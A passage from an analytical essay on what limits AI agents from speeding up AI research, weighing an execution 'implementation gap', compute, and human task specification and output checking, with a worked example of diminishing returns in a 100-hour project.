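Another objection is that agents are not yet good enough at the work between specifying a task and checking its output. *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 papers from five automated research systems and argued that such systems could produce ideas but could not carry out the experiments needed to test them properly. It called this the "implementation gap". Agents have become much better at coding since then, but the objection still has some force, because models in InnovationEval failed to match a published method even when given the paper.

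If execution is the main limit, people specify tasks and check outputs partly to make up for agents' failures in doing the work. Agents that execute tasks better would then reduce the time people spend checking, even if they were no better at judging research. The rise in OpenAI's success rates fits this, since each failed attempt avoided means one fewer brief to write and one fewer output to check.

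METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks, so readers can't tell how closely it considered review, research judgment or chips.

| Main limit | What should speed research up most | What would count against this view |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying and checking | Better briefs and quicker checks | The pace keeps rising while people spend as long as before at the two ends |
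| Compute | More chips for experiments | The pace keeps rising on a fixed budget for experiments |
| Execution | More capable agents, even with the same briefs and checks | Agents carry out known methods reliably, but research gets no faster |
| None in the near future | Better models, which help build better models | The pace levels off while models and budgets keep growing |

The evidence so far doesn't rule out a limit from task specification and output checking, because such a limit has little effect at first. In the 100-hour project, making the work between those two steps 3.5 times faster doubles the team's speed. Doubling the agent's speed again brings the project to 2.5 times its original pace, and doubling it once more brings it to only 2.9 times. A company could therefore speed up impressively for a year and see no sign of the limit until it was close to it.

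Tests over the next year or two should be more informative. If people can't cut those 30 hours, a team will never work four times as fast, however good its agents become. If a company's researchers become four times as productive with the same people setting goals and judging results, then either those jobs originally took less than a quarter of their time or agents have learned to do part of them.
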